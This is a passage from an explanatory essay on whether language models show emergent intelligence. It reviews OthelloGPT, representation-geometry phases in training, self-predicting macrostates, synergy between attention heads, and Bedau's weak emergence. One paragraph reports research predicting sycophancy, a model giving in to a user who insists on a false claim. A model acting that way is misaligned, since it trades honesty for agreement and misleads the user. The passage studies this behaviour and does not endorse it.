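Krakauer and colleagues accept at most that the models have emergent capabilities. They consider it unproven that the models have emergent intelligence, which is the use of a few compact ideas to solve many kinds of problem. A model that solves a problem nobody had solved before can't have memorised the solution, but its success doesn't show whether a few internal variables would predict how it reached that solution. The central part of their verdict therefore depends on evidence from inside the model.

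### A game board inside a model

Krakauer and colleagues consider internal models of the world the most suggestive evidence. Their example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model received only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, yet its hidden vectors contained information about the state of the whole board.

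In Othello, the board position is a natural coarse-graining of the sequence of moves. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps, and each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white. The legal moves depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so it doesn't matter how the game reached that position. Recording the board takes at most about 101 bits, while recording the order of 60 moves could take up to 272. Emergence in this sense doesn't depend on scale, because it concerns what one model represents.

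Krakauer and colleagues mention a doubt from another study, according to which the model's knowledge of the board is a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules instead of one compact procedure. They also think there is only weak evidence that the model uses its board representation to predict legal moves.

The first doubt concerns how the model computes the board, and a messy process can still produce a simple variable. The pressure of a gas results from many irregular collisions, yet it predicts how the gas will behave. The heuristics would count against emergence if later layers used them directly instead of using the board.

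The second doubt seems too strong, since Kenneth Li and colleagues edited the representation and found that the predicted moves generally changed to fit the edited board. However, the edits don't show that the board screens off the earlier moves, because the model could respond to the board and still use other information about the game. We could test this by comparing games that reach the same position by different routes. If the model gave different probabilities to the next moves, the order of the earlier moves would still affect its predictions. A heuristic such as "a disc placed recently probably still has its original colour" could cause this.

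The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a good candidate for a summary variable, because editing the few dimensions it occupies changes where the model breaks a line. But inserting "@@" disrupted the line break too, so other details of the text still matter. At best, the count approximately screens off those details, and only for the narrow task of line breaking.

### How the geometry changes during training

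The board and the character count are variables for particular tasks, but Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), looked for a change in the geometry as a whole. They took versions of models saved at different stages of training, ran each on 15,000 texts and collected the final hidden vector for each text. They then measured how the variance of these vectors was distributed across directions.

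One of their measures, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the vectors effectively use. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If two directions each have half the variance, RankMe is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.38, because the vectors lie mostly along a line. A second measure describes how quickly the variance falls from the direction with the most variance to those with less.

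The training loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases in models from the OLMo-2 and Pythia families:

- **Warm-up:** early in training, the vectors quickly collapsed onto a few dominant directions.
- **Expansion:** the effective number of dimensions then grew to two or three times its earlier value.
- **Compression:** the variance became concentrated in the dominant directions again.

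Li and colleagues compared these phases with abilities in Pythia models. To measure memorisation of short phrases, they compared each model's probabilities with those of a program that finds the longest matching passage in the training data and predicts what usually follows it. Agreement peaked towards the end of the expansion phase. Scores on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both expansion and compression. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, rose suddenly, mostly during compression.

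Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a tiny linear model in which some tokens were more frequent than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. The common tokens separated first, and the rare ones, which separated later, had to reuse the dominant directions. When either condition was removed, the space only expanded. The phases may therefore follow from ordinary features of training on language and need not mean that a language model has discovered a new way of solving problems.

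Li and colleagues' data show that the compression phase is different from the compression that Krakauer and colleagues require. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5% for a Pythia model with a billion parameters, and from 97.0% to 15.5% for a larger OLMo-2 model. Removing the top directions instead did little harm. Keeping so few directions could disrupt a model in many ways, but these results give no reason to think that the top ten are enough on their own.

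RankMe also describes a whole collection of vectors, so we can't use it to predict how a model will respond to a particular text. Models that behave identically can also have different RankMe values. Suppose the toy model's hidden vectors have equal variance in both directions, which gives a RankMe of 2. If we double the first entry of each vector and halve the second, adjusting the token vectors to compensate, the variances become 4 and 0.25 times their original values. RankMe falls to 1.25, but every output stays the same.

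Changes within one training run can still be informative, because training doesn't stretch the space arbitrarily. But Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. A stronger test would be to change the geometry during training and check whether answers to the trivia questions improve earlier or later.

### Summary variables that predict themselves

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested much more directly for the kind of coarse-graining that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. They used one small network to take all the hidden vectors that one middle layer had produced so far and compress them into 128 numbers, which they call the macrostate. A second small network predicted the next macrostate from the current one. Training adjusted both networks to make these predictions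 more accurate.

If x stands for the layer's hidden vectors and z for the macrostate, screening off means that

I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ, xₜ) ≈ I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Once we know the current macrostate, the hidden vectors should tell us almost nothing more about the next one.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this on models with 160 million and 20 billion parameters, using mathematical solutions and simple stories. The current macrostate predicted the next one with an R² between 0.908 and 0.979. They did the same with the raw hidden vectors, the vectors' 128 main directions and two kinds of learned features. In each of the four tests, the best R² among these alternatives was between 0.574 and 0.786.

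These figures are less decisive than they look, because any quantity that changes slowly is easy to predict from its previous value. Suppose we generate independent random numbers and keep a running average of the last 50. Each new average shares 49 of its 50 numbers with the previous one, so the old average predicts the new one with an R² of about 0.96, even though the numbers have no pattern. The macrostate can draw on all the text so far, so it could partly be such an average. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included features trained to vary slowly, and the earlier values of those features were poor predictors of their later ones. They didn't include a long running average of the hidden vectors, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

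Their other experiments provide better evidence that the macrostates track something useful. They sorted the macrostates from mathematical solutions into groups, which corresponded to phases such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. They then edited the hidden vectors to move the macrostate towards a chosen group. The larger model normally added the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one, but it used the formula n(n+1)/2 after they pushed it towards a group they had labelled "known formula retrieval". For the numbers from 1 to 61, it used the formula regardless of the edits, so the edits could only select a method that was already plausible for that question.

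In another test, they steered the model towards resolving ambiguities in the question. The expected behaviour appeared for 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 of 33 when they used the learned features.

They also tried to predict sycophancy, such as whether a model would give in to a user who kept insisting on a false claim. Predictions from the macrostate were better than chance with only the first 5 to 10% of a response, and they improved considerably when the training also included labels showing which responses were sycophantic. A summary that predicts itself well therefore isn't necessarily good for predicting a particular behaviour.

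Of these studies, this one comes closest to meeting the coarse-graining test. The macrostates are positions in a space far smaller than the original, they change in fairly regular ways, and moving them changes what the model does. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu evaluated predictions only one step ahead, so we don't know how long the predictor could continue by itself before its errors grew too large. Fluid dynamics, by contrast, can predict a flow for many steps without new measurements of the molecules.

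### Synergy between attention heads

Another approach is to measure how far a whole exceeds its parts. An example is the small network that detects when exactly one of two switches is on. If each switch is on half the time, independently of the other, one switch alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together give one full bit. This information is "synergistic", meaning that it is available only from both switches together. If two thermometers show the same temperature, their information is "redundant" because either one would be enough.

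Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters. They divide the information that two parts give about an outcome into four amounts:

total = redundant + unique to the first part + unique to the second part + synergistic

Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers must define one of them separately. Several definitions are in use, and some rest on conflicting principles. The number of terms also grows so quickly with the number of parts that a full calculation becomes impractical for six or more.

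Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, therefore studied attention heads in pairs. While a model wrote 100 tokens, they recorded the size of each head's output at every token and calculated the synergy and redundancy of each pair over time. In several model families, heads in the middle layers were relatively synergistic, and those in the early and late layers relatively redundant. In a Pythia model, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

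Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced scores on mathematics problems more than adding noise to the same number of random or redundant heads. We would expect this if redundant heads can replace one another, as the backup heads in the name-copying circuit do. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning worked better when restricted to the more synergistic half of the heads than when restricted to the more redundant half. There was no such difference when the model was trained on worked solutions.

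The measurements reflect something about how the heads work together, but they don't identify a simpler description of the model. The size of a head's output leaves out its direction, which carries much of the information that other components use. Synergy also isn't unusual. The circuit in a calculator that adds two binary digits has to detect when exactly one of them is 1, so it has a full bit of synergy if both digits are random. Synergy alone is therefore about as weak a requirement for emergence as having a systemic property.

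One of the tests that Riedl and Rosas describe comes closer to coarse-graining. It asks whether a summary variable V predicts its own future better than the parts do when we add up their separate predictions:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where the X's are the parts. Imagine two switches that change at random, except that the number of switches that are on always stays odd or always stays even. Let V record which of these is the case. V predicts itself perfectly, which is worth one bit if odd and even are equally likely, and neither switch alone says anything about it. Ψ is 1, so V passes. It also screens off the switches, since knowing their positions adds nothing to our prediction of V.

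Now suppose both switches are always in the same position and never move, and V records whether they are on. V's current value still predicts its future value perfectly, and V summarises two switches with one number. But each switch also predicts that future value perfectly, so Ψ is 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that redundancy can lower the score. A summary can be simple and predictive because many parts carry the same information, so a low Ψ doesn't prove that a model lacks the coarse-graining Krakauer and colleagues are looking for.

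### Whether a good summary rules out weak emergence

If researchers found a short geometric rule that predicted a model's behaviour without running the model, Krakauer and colleagues would count it as strong evidence of emergence. But Bedau calls a fact weakly emergent only if we can't derive it without simulating the system, so for him the rule would seem to show that the behaviour is not emergent.

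In the Game of Life, a pattern can be emergent in one of the two senses without being emergent in the other. A short summary of the glider's behavior makes simulating it unnecessary, but no summary or shortcut is known for the irregular growth of the R-pentomino.

However, the two senses can apply to different facts about one system. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied this in cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they looked for a simpler automaton to stand in for the original. Summarising the starting state and then running the simpler automaton for fewer steps had to give the same answer as running the original and then summarising the result.

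For example, suppose each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. After two steps, each cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells two places away was 1 at the start, so the even-numbered cells depend only on even-numbered cells. We can discard the odd-numbered ones, run the same rule for half as many steps and still get every even-numbered cell right.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a cellular automaton can have a predictable summary even when there is no general shortcut for predicting its detailed behaviour. Their later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, points out that physicists usually need only coarse-grained or statistical information. A language model could be similar. We may have to run it to learn the exact wording of a long answer, but we can often predict which language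 the answer will be in.

Bedau also allows weakly emergent systems to have laws at the level of the whole, since his definition covers laws as well as single facts. In *Supple Laws in Psychology and Biology*, he argues that the models used in artificial life, where large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts, explain certain flexible laws in biology. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he defends a kind of explanation at the level of the whole that is compatible with weak emergence.

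This removes much of the tension, because finding a regularity by observation is different from deriving it. Consider again the rule that each added "it is not true that" reverses the toy model's final vector:

| What is true of the rule | A simpler description exists | Weakly emergent |
|---|---|---|
| We can prove it from the weights without running the model | Yes | No |
| It holds, but only runs on many texts can establish it | Yes | Yes, the rule itself |
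| No such rule holds, and there is no other shortcut | No | Yes, the individual outputs |

In the second row, both senses apply to the same regularity. We needed simulations to establish the rule, but once we have it, we can predict new answers without running the model on them. The geometric regularities in language models may belong in this row, since researchers found them all by running the models. They would move to the first row if someone derived them from the weights. Bedau claims that even an ideal calculator would have to simulate. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) argues that whether this is true depends on which theories the calculator is allowed to use. A new theory of a model's geometry might make simulation unnecessary.

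So far, the shortcuts are only partial. To obtain Ustaomeroglu and Qu's macrostate, we have to run the model on the conversation and the beginning of its response. We can then predict sycophancy without running the model on the remaining 90 to 95% of the response. We could predict line breaks without running the model by counting the characters ourselves, but we would then be using a rule about the text rather than the geometry.
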